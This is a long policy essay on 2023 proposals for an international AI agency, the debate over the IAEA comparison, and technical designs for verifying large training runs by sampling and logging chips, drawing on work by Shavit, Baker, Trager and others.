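The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration agreeing that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on its safety, but did not create an agency or start to negotiate one. Sunak announced that Bengio would lead the scientific report. On the second day, several companies and a smaller group of governments, not including China,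 agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but the arrangement was voluntary.

Two days before the summit, President Biden had gone a little further by ordering companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had suggested a similar step for individual countries, but Biden's order differed in relying on companies to report their own figures.

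### What each model would need

| Caller | Date in 2023 | Model | Powers or tasks sought | On checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth | Mid-April | CERN | One secure facility, with all other attempts illegal | Control of access to chips, but no way to find illegal projects |
| Marcus and Reuel | 18 April | IAEA, ICAO | A neutral agency to find technical and policy solutions | The IAEA as a precedent, but no method for AI |
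| Altman | 16 May | IAEA | US licensing, then international standards | US influence over chips and companies |
| Marcus | 16 May | CERN | Joint research on AI safety | Nothing |
| Coons | 16 May | IPCC | A shared scientific baseline | Nothing |
| OpenAI | 22 May | IAEA | Inspections, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment, security rules | Tracking of compute and energy use |
| Sunak | By 12 June | IAEA | None reported | Nothing reported |
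| Guterres | 12 June | IAEA | Expertise and some regulatory functions | Nothing |
| Guterres | 18 July | IAEA, ICAO, IPCC | Monitoring and governance that states agree on | A warning that AI tools leave little trace |
| Von der Leyen | September | IPCC | Scientific advice to governments | Nothing |
| Suleyman and Schmidt | October | IPCC | Regular reports on capabilities and risks | Nothing |
| Hassabis | October | IPCC, then CERN, then perhaps IAEA | Reports, then research, then audits | Audits, but no method |
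| Sunak | 26 October | IPCC | A report on the state of the science | Nothing |

Governments need something like the IPCC when they disagree about the facts, and something like CERN when they want to share the cost of research. Neither requires anyone to check what a rival is doing at home, so the blanks beside those models in the table are not shortcomings. Governments need something like the IAEA when each would gain by breaking a rule that the others keep. Those who called for an IAEA for AI therefore had to explain how anyone would detect a violation, but only OpenAI suggested something for inspectors to measure.

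Unlike other proposals modelled on CERN, Hogarth's would need verification, because it adds a worldwide ban to the shared laboratory.

Hassabis's sequence shows how the models could support one another. A scientific panel might help governments agree on a compute threshold, and a joint laboratory might develop ways to check compliance. Someone would still have to negotiate the right to enter another country's data centres, because neither body would secure it on its own.

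### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspected that companies had self-interested reasons for these proposals. An international agency would take many years to set up, if governments ever agreed to one, and in the meantime a company could say it supported regulation while resisting the rules that legislators were about to pass. Time magazine reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to soften parts of the AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had argued that talk of existentially dangerous AI was hype that brought companies attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

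Marcus, one of the most prominent advocates of an international agency, also worried about who would control the regulator. He said in the Taipei Times (2023) that the big companies were "not necessarily interested in the rest of us". In a presentation that recommended both national agencies and an international one, he described "the nightmare" as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to supervise it. Licences can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, which are less able to afford the lawyers and tests. Guterres, who had met Altman with his senior staff, said in June that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean" by regulation.

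In *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, feared an agency powerful enough to monitor how people used AI and punish uses it had not approved. Other critics feared instead that the agency would never be created.

OpenAI's text partly answers these charges. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, so the burden would fall first on the largest developers, including OpenAI. Individual countries, not the agency, would decide questions such as what an AI may say. Altman had also asked the Senate for a US licensing body, which would have had power over his company much sooner than any world organisation. Several supporters of international oversight had no AI company to protect.

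The lobbying in Brussels is the critics' strongest evidence because it concerned a pending law. It is not conclusive, since a company can sincerely want strict rules for future systems and looser ones for the products it already sells. OpenAI had publicly drawn this distinction in May. But supporting an international agency required almost nothing of a company in 2023, so that support alone is weak evidence of what the company would have accepted.

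Altman's later statements also support this. According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025), he told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) quoted him as asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony, but that it had not. He may have meant what he said in 2023 and changed his mind as the politics in Washington changed. He was free to do so because nothing he had proposed bound OpenAI.

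## Researchers' designs for an AI agency in 2023, and the dispute over the nuclear comparison

Between July and October 2023, researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies tried to design the kind of agency Altman and Guterres had asked for. They worked out what such a body would do and how it could pressure a country that ignored it, but they wrote far less about inspection. That summer, several arms control specialists also argued that the IAEA was the wrong model to start from.

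### Four bodies with separate jobs

In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed the jobs that an international body might do and sorted them into four possible institutions. Several of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The precedents it cited included the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

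| Body | Precedents | What it would do | Admitted difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | Little research to assess, and pressure from governments |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, IAEA, FATF | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting, reluctant states and the choice of which systems to cover |
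| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Buy or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it | The spread of dangerous technology, and countries without the infrastructure or training to benefit |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, ITER (a fusion project) | Carry out joint research on making AI safe | Companies that refuse access to their models, and the loss of safety researchers from those companies |

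The commission would have less research to rely on than the IPCC has. Ho and colleagues noted that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Governments would probably nominate the experts, who would have no established science to cite when politicians pressed them for a particular answer.

Of the bodies Ho and colleagues described, only the Governance Organization would check what anyone was doing, and they qualified even that with "possibly". In the mildest version, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter organisation could audit national regulators, as ICAO does. The strictest would find and inspect large data centres, an approach Ho and colleagues compared in part to IAEA safeguards.

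Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. A government might refuse to join an arms control treaty for AI because it feared that others would cheat in secret, or that inspectors would pass its secrets to a rival. The researchers thought that large projects might be easier to track because they use so much compute. They also suggested that automated monitoring, perhaps using AI, could examine a training run without exposing secrets, but did not describe how it would work.

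Such monitoring would depend on governments negotiating access. Earlier negotiators had struggled over inspections for chemical weapons and had failed to agree on an inspection system for biological weapons. The paper left the method of inspection, and the terms a government might accept, to later research.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out one design in much more detail. Its co-authors included Ho and Anka Reuel, who had called for a neutral agency in April. The paper proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, judging whether each had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. National regulators would supervise the companies.

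The idea came from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets must meet at least some of the standards.

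The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails. The FATF checks whether a country has suitable laws and whether its authorities use them effectively. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

For AI, the system would start with licences. A certified country might have to license any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry out such runs, and data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. The two thresholds fit together fairly well, since 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Data centre operators would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed companies and report customers who were training large models.

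A country without a certificate would lose trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues also considered making these bans a condition of certification. Governments usually have to decide to punish a violator, and each would prefer to leave the cost to others. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and a government that made an exception would risk its own certificate. The weakness, which Trager and colleagues acknowledged, is that if one large market left, others could follow in turn.

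They cited two trends as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. These figures are encouraging but do not prove much. Aircraft themselves also became much safer over those 75 years, and countries can comply with the FATF's recommendations without reducing money laundering, which is very hard to measure.

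AI is also harder to stop at a border than a ship or an aeroplane. It can arrive over the internet, and a customs officer looking at a machine part cannot tell which AI model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues expected that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. Until they did, the trade ban would itself be hard to verify.

Leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators would protect trade secrets. International inspectors who studied the most advanced models might take the techniques home, as Trager and colleagues said some states were believed to have done through the IAEA. But with national inspection, the countries with the most advanced companies would vouch for themselves. Trager and colleagues quoted Hans Blix, who once compared the IAEA to a company that inspects lifts and pointed out that a certificate from the building's owner would be less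 credible. They used his remark to support an optional service in which the organisation would inspect companies for countries without a capable regulator. His point applies at least as strongly to the United States and China, which they expected to inspect their own companies.

The scheme excluded military and intelligence projects because arms control is slow and private companies were doing most of the advanced work. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, and the US government invested about $3 billion. But the exclusion meant that a government could escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

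Trager and colleagues assumed that regulators would be able to confirm that a licensed project had run on the hardware its developer named, and cited the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for the method. They recommended that governments "explore" a registry of AI chips with unique identification numbers. They did not explain how a foreign government could check that a national regulator's reports were true.

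### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a facility similar to Hogarth's. One laboratory, isolated from the internet, would develop advanced AI for its member states. Hausenloy and colleagues did not want to rely on testing finished models, because a system might become dangerous during training.

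Members would ban training anywhere else that used more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Trager and colleagues had used as an example of the threshold above which a developer should need a licence. A ban at that level would have been severe, since GPT-4 had probably taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

Member states would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that this required no new domestic monitoring because cloud companies already measure what their customers use. That may be true where a developer rents chips from an honest provider, but those measurements would not help with a government that owned its own data centre or a provider that falsified its records to protect a national project.

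Hausenloy and colleagues proposed making member states responsible for "mutual verification" and mentioned direct access to data centres as one possibility. They also wanted a directory of AI chips, since almost any company could buy an H100 and nobody was keeping track. But they explicitly did not address whether the plan was politically feasible or what rules would be needed to enforce the ban, and a government would want answers to both before it gave up its own AI projects.

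By then there were many proposals, and Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed them in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. They found seven models for an institution: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and distributing the benefits of AI. Of these, enforcement most plainly needs inspectors. A review like this can show which institutions depend on verification, but the inspection methods have to come from other work.

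The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one. This could make an inspectorate easier to set up, because governments would not first have to agree about research or benefits, but the countries with the most chips would still have to admit its inspectors.

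### Software and the chips it runs on

Two articles from June 2023 argued against the nuclear comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, praised the IAEA's record but thought its methods would fail if applied to AI. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, doubted that anyone had yet shown how AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

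Afina and Lewis first noted that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is mostly software, which they considered "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially when developers publish their models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) later added that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little further.

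The main reply is that AI software needs chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Only a few countries can make the best ones. Afina and Lewis partly conceded the point about hardware when they wrote that training can require supercomputers.

Counting chips is a good way to monitor the largest training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but a poor way to monitor finished models. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 fits into the memory of five H100s, and no inspectorate could search a country for five chips. Trager and colleagues accepted that many more people can run an advanced model than can create one. Counting chips might prevent someone from training a forbidden model, but it would do little about a model that others had already copied or stolen.

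Chips also show less evidence of past use than nuclear plants do. A chip that was used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that was used to forecast the weather. Inspectors who arrived after the training had finished would have to rely on whatever records they could trust.

The Peace Research Center Prague (2024) also pointed out that the IAEA can plan its work around 8 kg of plutonium, but a significant quantity of compute will always be "a moving target" because algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2027. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering the threshold over time. Counting chips may therefore be useful to inspectors for only a limited number of years.

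### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Afina and Lewis also objected that people use AI in every part of society, while nuclear weapons have one purpose. A compute threshold partly addresses this problem. A hospital that uses a small model to read scans would stay far below 10²⁴ FLOP, so none of these designs would restrict it.

Inspectors would face the same difficulty inside large data centres, which do many kinds of legitimate work. A nuclear inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but chips have no comparable property.

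AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison also raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models and puts too much emphasis on weapons. The warning about false hopes is fair for finished models, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, because inspectors would look for data centres, not copies of the model.

According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also objected that private enterprise plays the dominant role in AI. I think this is the easiest objection to answer.

 

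Private companies own many nuclear plants too, and governments oblige them to admit inspectors. The licences Trager and colleagues proposed would work the same way, and a rule about data centres can apply to whoever owns them. The shortage of expertise outside the industry would still be a problem. Trager and colleagues noted that most people able to write technical standards for advanced AI worked at a few private organisations, so an agency would depend on the companies it was supposed to check.

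### What counting chips cannot settle

Some of the objections were political and had little to do with chips. Governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, and that the fear of one was drawing attention away from harms already documented, particularly to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Stewart argued that states would not act together until they agreed on what the danger was and that it was credible.

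An accurate count of the world's chips would not produce that agreement. The scientific commission that Ho and colleagues proposed might have helped. The Bletchley declaration in November mentioned catastrophic harm but set no limits. A year later, in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) still found much debate about whether, when and how such threats would arise.

Afina and Lewis instead suggested staged releases and audits like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international agency that would draw on the IPCC or on the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules for radio. These arrangements would help a government find out whether a product is safe, but not whether another government was secretly training a model that both had promised not to build. Much of the dispute arose because the critics were mostly thinking about products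 and their users, while OpenAI's proposal was about a few very large projects.

Time was another concern, because the IAEA's safeguards took decades to develop and AI was changing within months. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treated those decades as experience that AI regulators could learn from. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. They pointed to the convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944.

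The aviation example shows that governments can write a founding treaty quickly when they want the same thing. They all wanted safe international flights, and none had to open its most valuable technology to a rival, as some would under an AI agreement.

Trager and colleagues themselves identified what may be the most serious difference between nuclear and AI verification. The permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without them. The leading AI powers are competing with each other, so an AI agency would have to inspect the strongest countries first. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the IAEA was founded during a tense phase of the Cold War. Rivals can evidently set up an agency together, but the IAEA mostly inspected countries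 other than the rivals that founded it.

Enforcement depends on the same powers. Wasil described how the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, while Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Trager and colleagues proposed trade bans, which would avoid the veto and work well against a small country that needed foreign chips. But few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China.

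Chatham House (2026), the London institute that had published Afina and Lewis's article, wrote that international governance of AI had failed because the technology's political economy made coordination "close to impossible", not because of a lack of foresight. This goes further than Stewart's objection. If it is right, governments could agree about the danger and still fail to act, because those ahead in AI have too much to lose from limits. Chatham House advised states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and to plan how they would coordinate afterwards. Such a crisis might persuade governments to negotiate within weeks, and they would then need an inspection method that had already been tested.

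## What could be verified in 2023, and why so little was ready

In early 2023 nobody had tested a way to inspect large training runs. Governments could have looked for large data centres in satellite images, and counted the chips if the owners let them in, but they could not have found out what the chips had computed.

Two papers published that spring came closest to filling the gap. One set out a technical design for checking what chips had been doing, and the other studied nuclear inspections to find out whether something similar would be practical for AI. Both mostly described work that other people still had to do.

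### Shavit's design

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check whether anyone had broken a rule about large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) He assumed that the party being inspected, the prover, was willing to break the rule, but only if it could still appear to comply. It would hand over any records the inspectors requested, but might forge them. It might also be a government with skilled hackers and unlimited unsupervised access to its own chips.

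The design relies on each chip holding a share of a large model's parameters, or weights, in memory and updating that share at every training step. The values at any moment depend on the training data, the order in which the data were used and the developer's settings. Anyone with a copy of those values can test a claimed history of the training run against them.

The first step takes place on the chip. Its firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory. If the timing were predictable, the owner could load harmless weights just before each copy. The owner would keep the copy, called a snapshot. The firmware would hash the snapshot and either store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts, so that the owner could not substitute a different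 snapshot later.

Next, the prover keeps a record of each training run, which Shavit calls a transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the prover gives the verifier only hashes of these files. When inspectors find the hash of a snapshot on a chip, the prover must identify the transcript of the run that produced it.

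The two sides then check the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they repeat only a few short stretches. They start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the data that came next, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Small variations in the hardware prevent an exact match even when the transcript is accurate. If the transcript passes, the verifier can run programs on the cluster to add up the compute, search the data for prohibited material or test the finished model. The verifier learns the results without seeing the files.

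Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the chips, confirming each serial number, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but Shavit expected most such attacks to leave physical damage that would be very hard to hide. A prover that did not want foreigners in its data centre could remove the storage drives and send the selected servers to a neutral site.

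The last part is a directory of who owns each chip. Without it, a prover could secretly buy chips and keep them out of the sample. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the kind of chips needed for efficient training. Monitors could count the chips at these factories and track each one to its first owner, and owners would report later sales and losses.

### How many chips inspectors would need to check

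Suppose a country has declared a million H100s and has secretly used 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a prohibited run the size of GPT-4's. Inspectors choose 300 chips at random. Each choice has a 99 per cent chance of missing the 10,000, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors who check three chips in every 10,000 would therefore catch the violation about 95 per cent of the time. The size of the stock hardly affects the number of checks needed. If the country had 100,000 chips and had misused 1,000, inspectors would still need to check 300. They would need many more checks if a smaller share of the chips were in violation. If the share were 0.1 per cent, 300 checks would find a misused chip only 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent.

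The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose from a complete list. A hidden chip has no chance of selection, so a run that used only hidden chips would escape however many declared ones the inspectors examined. The choice must also be truly random, and the owner must not learn of it in time to swap or alter the chips. (The calculation treats each choice as independent, which slightly understates the chance of success if inspectors never pick the same chip twice.)

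Finally, inspectors must be able to tell from a chip whether it took part in the run. If they could recognise only half of the violating chips they examined, their chance of success would fall to 78 per cent. In 2023 chips kept no record of whether they had taken part, so inspectors would have learned almost nothing even by examining all one million.

Shavit's formula allows for the possibility that a chip took part in the run but saved no snapshot. In the simplest case, where inspectors sample once over the length of the run, the number of chips they must check is:

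s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))), where q = H / (aTC)

Here p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants and q is the share of the prover's chips that took part in the run. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the prover owns. The average number of snapshots a chip saves in a day is f. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. At that rate, the inspectors' chance of success in the example above falls only from 95 to 94 per cent.

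A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the owner could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore calculated the chance of catching runs that reach at least twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set the trigger at half the real limit. The table gives some of his results for H100s, assuming the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

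| Size of run | Checks a year if the prover owns 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the prover owns 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs take far fewer checks to catch because they occupy more chips. Faster chips increase the number of checks because a run needs fewer of them. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and found that catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, in which case 232 inspectors would be enough. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. Shavit suggested that companies practise inspections with non-profit groups and governments, partly to get better estimates of the cost.

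Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help a cheat, because inspectors come back every month and would have more chances to sample each chip. Shavit estimated that it would raise the chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent. A cheat would do better if several companies each contributed a few chips, perhaps on their government's orders. Inspectors could respond by sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner, but this would take so many checks that it would probably work only for the largest training runs.

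### What Shavit left unsolved

Shavit described the paper as a high-level design and a list of open problems. He wrote that if some of these problems proved unsolvable, the design would need changes or more modest goals.

The hardest problem was probably verifying the transcript. The idea of repeating short stretches of training came from Proof-of-Learning, a method other researchers had published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. It was meant to defeat a thief who had the finished model but did not know how its owner had trained it. A government cheating on a treaty would know how its model was trained, and might be willing to use more compute to forge a transcript than it used for the original run. Researchers had already found ways to fool the 2021 method without these advantages.

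By Shavit's definition, a secure method would nearly always accept an honest transcript, and forging a transcript would take more compute than a cheater could obtain. He left the method to future research but suggested some partial defences. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. The prover could also have its chips record a hash of the data and settings before training began, when the prover could not yet know which weights the firmware would copy. But it is not clear how to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own data during training. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023.

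AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip's firmware to detect whether the chip was training a model. Until someone found one, owners would have to exempt some chips from the logging, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest. This is a serious weakness, since a cheat would presumably use the exempt chips for the prohibited run. Even on a chip that was training a model, the firmware would have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of the memory.

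Companies had also already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of these chips had no suitable security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The chips would matter less as faster ones came out, but for some years a training run small enough to use only these older chips could escape notice.

The verifier would also have to trust the firmware. A chipmaker secretly working with the prover could approve firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. China would have reason to worry about this in any agreement with the United States, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Shavit recommended security components with designs that anyone could examine, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one. However, examining the design would not prove that the factory had followed it.

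The cost was also uncertain, because nobody had built the system. Pausing chips, storing transcripts and repeating parts of the training would all use resources. Shavit thought developers would accept an extra 1 per cent on their computing costs much more readily than 20 per cent, but he could not say which the system was more likely to add.

### Baker's study of nuclear inspections

Baker did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though he wrote that it did not necessarily represent the company's views. The research came out in April 2023, a month before OpenAI's founders proposed something like an IAEA, so some people at the company presumably knew how much preparation such an agency would need.

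He reviewed three types of nuclear agreement:

| Type of agreement | Main methods | Track record |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | State declarations, IAEA inspections and tips from intelligence agencies | No known diversion of a significant quantity from a safeguarded facility, but the older safeguards missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| US agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia to limit weapons | Satellites at first, then exchanges of data and on-site inspections | Mostly kept, with one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three treaties with extensive inspections |
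| Bans on nuclear tests | Remote sensors that detect sound, tremors and radioactive particles | No clear violation, and the sensors detected all six known North Korean tests |

In each category, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure. But few states were known to have tried to cheat under these systems. Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, the stronger form of safeguards introduced after Iraq. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than their treaties allowed. Any perfectly hidden violation would also be missing from the record, although Baker thought these were probably rare, since countries usually want others to know they have the bomb.

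The agreements between Washington and Moscow are the closest precedent for a deal between AI rivals. The first ones, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. By the end of the 1980s inspectors were visiting missile bases, where they mostly counted and measured. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors of AI chips would need a similar way to check one fact without seeing everything else, which Shavit had tried to provide with the trusted cluster.

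Baker also estimated what inspections of AI chips would cost, using three rough comparisons with the IAEA. The agency carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, and fewer with the newest AI chips, so inspectors could visit each one several times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total.

To estimate how many items inspectors would have to check, he imagined a future with 2.5 billion AI chips in which a violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the violation. By his estimate, the IAEA already checked about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year. He expected the burden, relative to the size of the world economy, to be less than ten times the IAEA's, and possibly smaller.

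The third comparison was lost production. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, which greatly exaggerates the loss. On these assumptions, inspections would reduce world output by about 0.006 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections.

Baker called the estimates "extremely rough", and they exclude the cost of redesigning chips and any slowdown from the logging. Even so, they suggest that sending inspectors to data centres would be affordable. In 2023, however, inspections would not have been worth the money, because inspectors could not have learned anything useful from the chips.

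As preparation, he called for secure and affordable ways to check hardware, which would address that problem. He also called for an early, limited verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments strengthen it quickly.

He took the idea of starting small from the history of nuclear inspections, which governments strengthened in stages. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency began taking environmental samples and asking for design information earlier, having found that its existing agreements already allowed both. Measures that national parliaments had to ratify took years longer. An AI agency that could adopt new inspection methods by a majority vote would probably improve faster than one that needed a new treaty each time.

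Baker also sketched how inspectors could track AI chips. They would monitor the factories, ask data centres to produce chips with randomly chosen serial numbers, and watch companies destroy old chips. Data centres might have to keep new chips for a minimum period, so that owners could not repeatedly claim to have just shipped out the chips inspectors asked to see. Inspectors would have several independent checks against each way of hiding chips. Baker labelled the plan hypothetical. It would show where the chips were, but not what they were computing.

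### Why so little was ready

Little was ready in 2023 largely because the subject was new. Researchers had only recently come to see compute as something governments could control. Shavit's short history of the subject listed a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as early work, and an overview by Sastry and colleagues was still unpublished. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China only in October 2022. Most of the rules governments had drafted by then, such as the EU's proposed AI Act and China's register of recommendation algorithms, dealt with products. There was little reason to design inspections for very large training runs before companies started doing them.

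States also showed little demand for verification. Baker judged that AI security was "a relatively low priority" for them, and expected them to be less willing to accept costly or intrusive checks than they had been for nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made nuclear arms control more urgent, and AI had produced no comparable scare.

Governments fund verification when they care about it, as nuclear budgets show. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests spent about $100 million on verification in 2020, even though its treaty had never come into force. Governments were willing to build the sensors early because they had already agreed on what the sensors should detect. AI had no comparable programme in 2023. It is a fairly safe inference that low demand held back research on AI verification, since governments would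 be the main users of any method for verifying a treaty.

There was also no agreed rule to verify. Shavit's design could check the amount of compute, the type of data, the training methods or the model's test results. He left the choice of thresholds to future work because nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. The choice of rule affects how much inspectors need to see. A rule about training data, for example, would require them to examine a transcript. Still, Shavit designed a system without knowing the rule, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. The lack of verification also makes a rule harder to agree on, because governments hesitate to accept one they cannot check.

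Very few people seem to have been working on the problem, though two papers are limited evidence. Baker knew of no earlier study like his own. He and Shavit thank each other in their papers, and each relies on the other for the part of the problem he does not cover. Neither paper gives a figure for research funding, so the claim that there was little money is inferred from how little research existed.

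There is more direct evidence that chips were not designed for inspection, because Shavit listed the features that many of them lacked. Customers pay for speed, and chipmakers had no commercial reason to record a chip's activity for a foreign inspector. But some of the security features he wanted were already good industry practice, and the newest chips may have had them. Companies that spend heavily on training a model also want to protect it from theft. So the hardware was less of an obstacle than the missing firmware and the lack of a reliable way to check transcripts.

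Fear of exposing secrets has blocked inspections before, as it did in the first agreements between Washington and Moscow. The worry may be greater with AI, because a trained model is a file, and a spy who copies it has the finished product. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report saying there had been no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information since 1970. Other researchers have repeated suspicions that some states learned nuclear techniques through the agency, and a government may refuse inspectors on suspicion alone. But in 2023 nobody had formally asked the United States or China to open its data centres, so there is little direct evidence of how they would have answered. Fear of exposing secrets also doesn't explain why so few people had tried to design an inspection that would protect them.

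The main causes were probably the novelty of the subject and the lack of demand from states. The other obstacles made the gap hard to close quickly once politicians took an interest. A government could have hired more researchers in the summer of 2023, but it could not have added security features to chips already in use, and nobody had invented a method of checking transcripts.

### Policy windows

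A theory by the American political scientist John Kingdon helps explain why this lack of preparation mattered. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains that he noticed a pattern in how US health and transport issues reached policymakers in the 1970s and 1980s. He described three "streams" that develop largely separately: the problems people are worried about, the policies specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment. A new policy becomes possible when all three come together.

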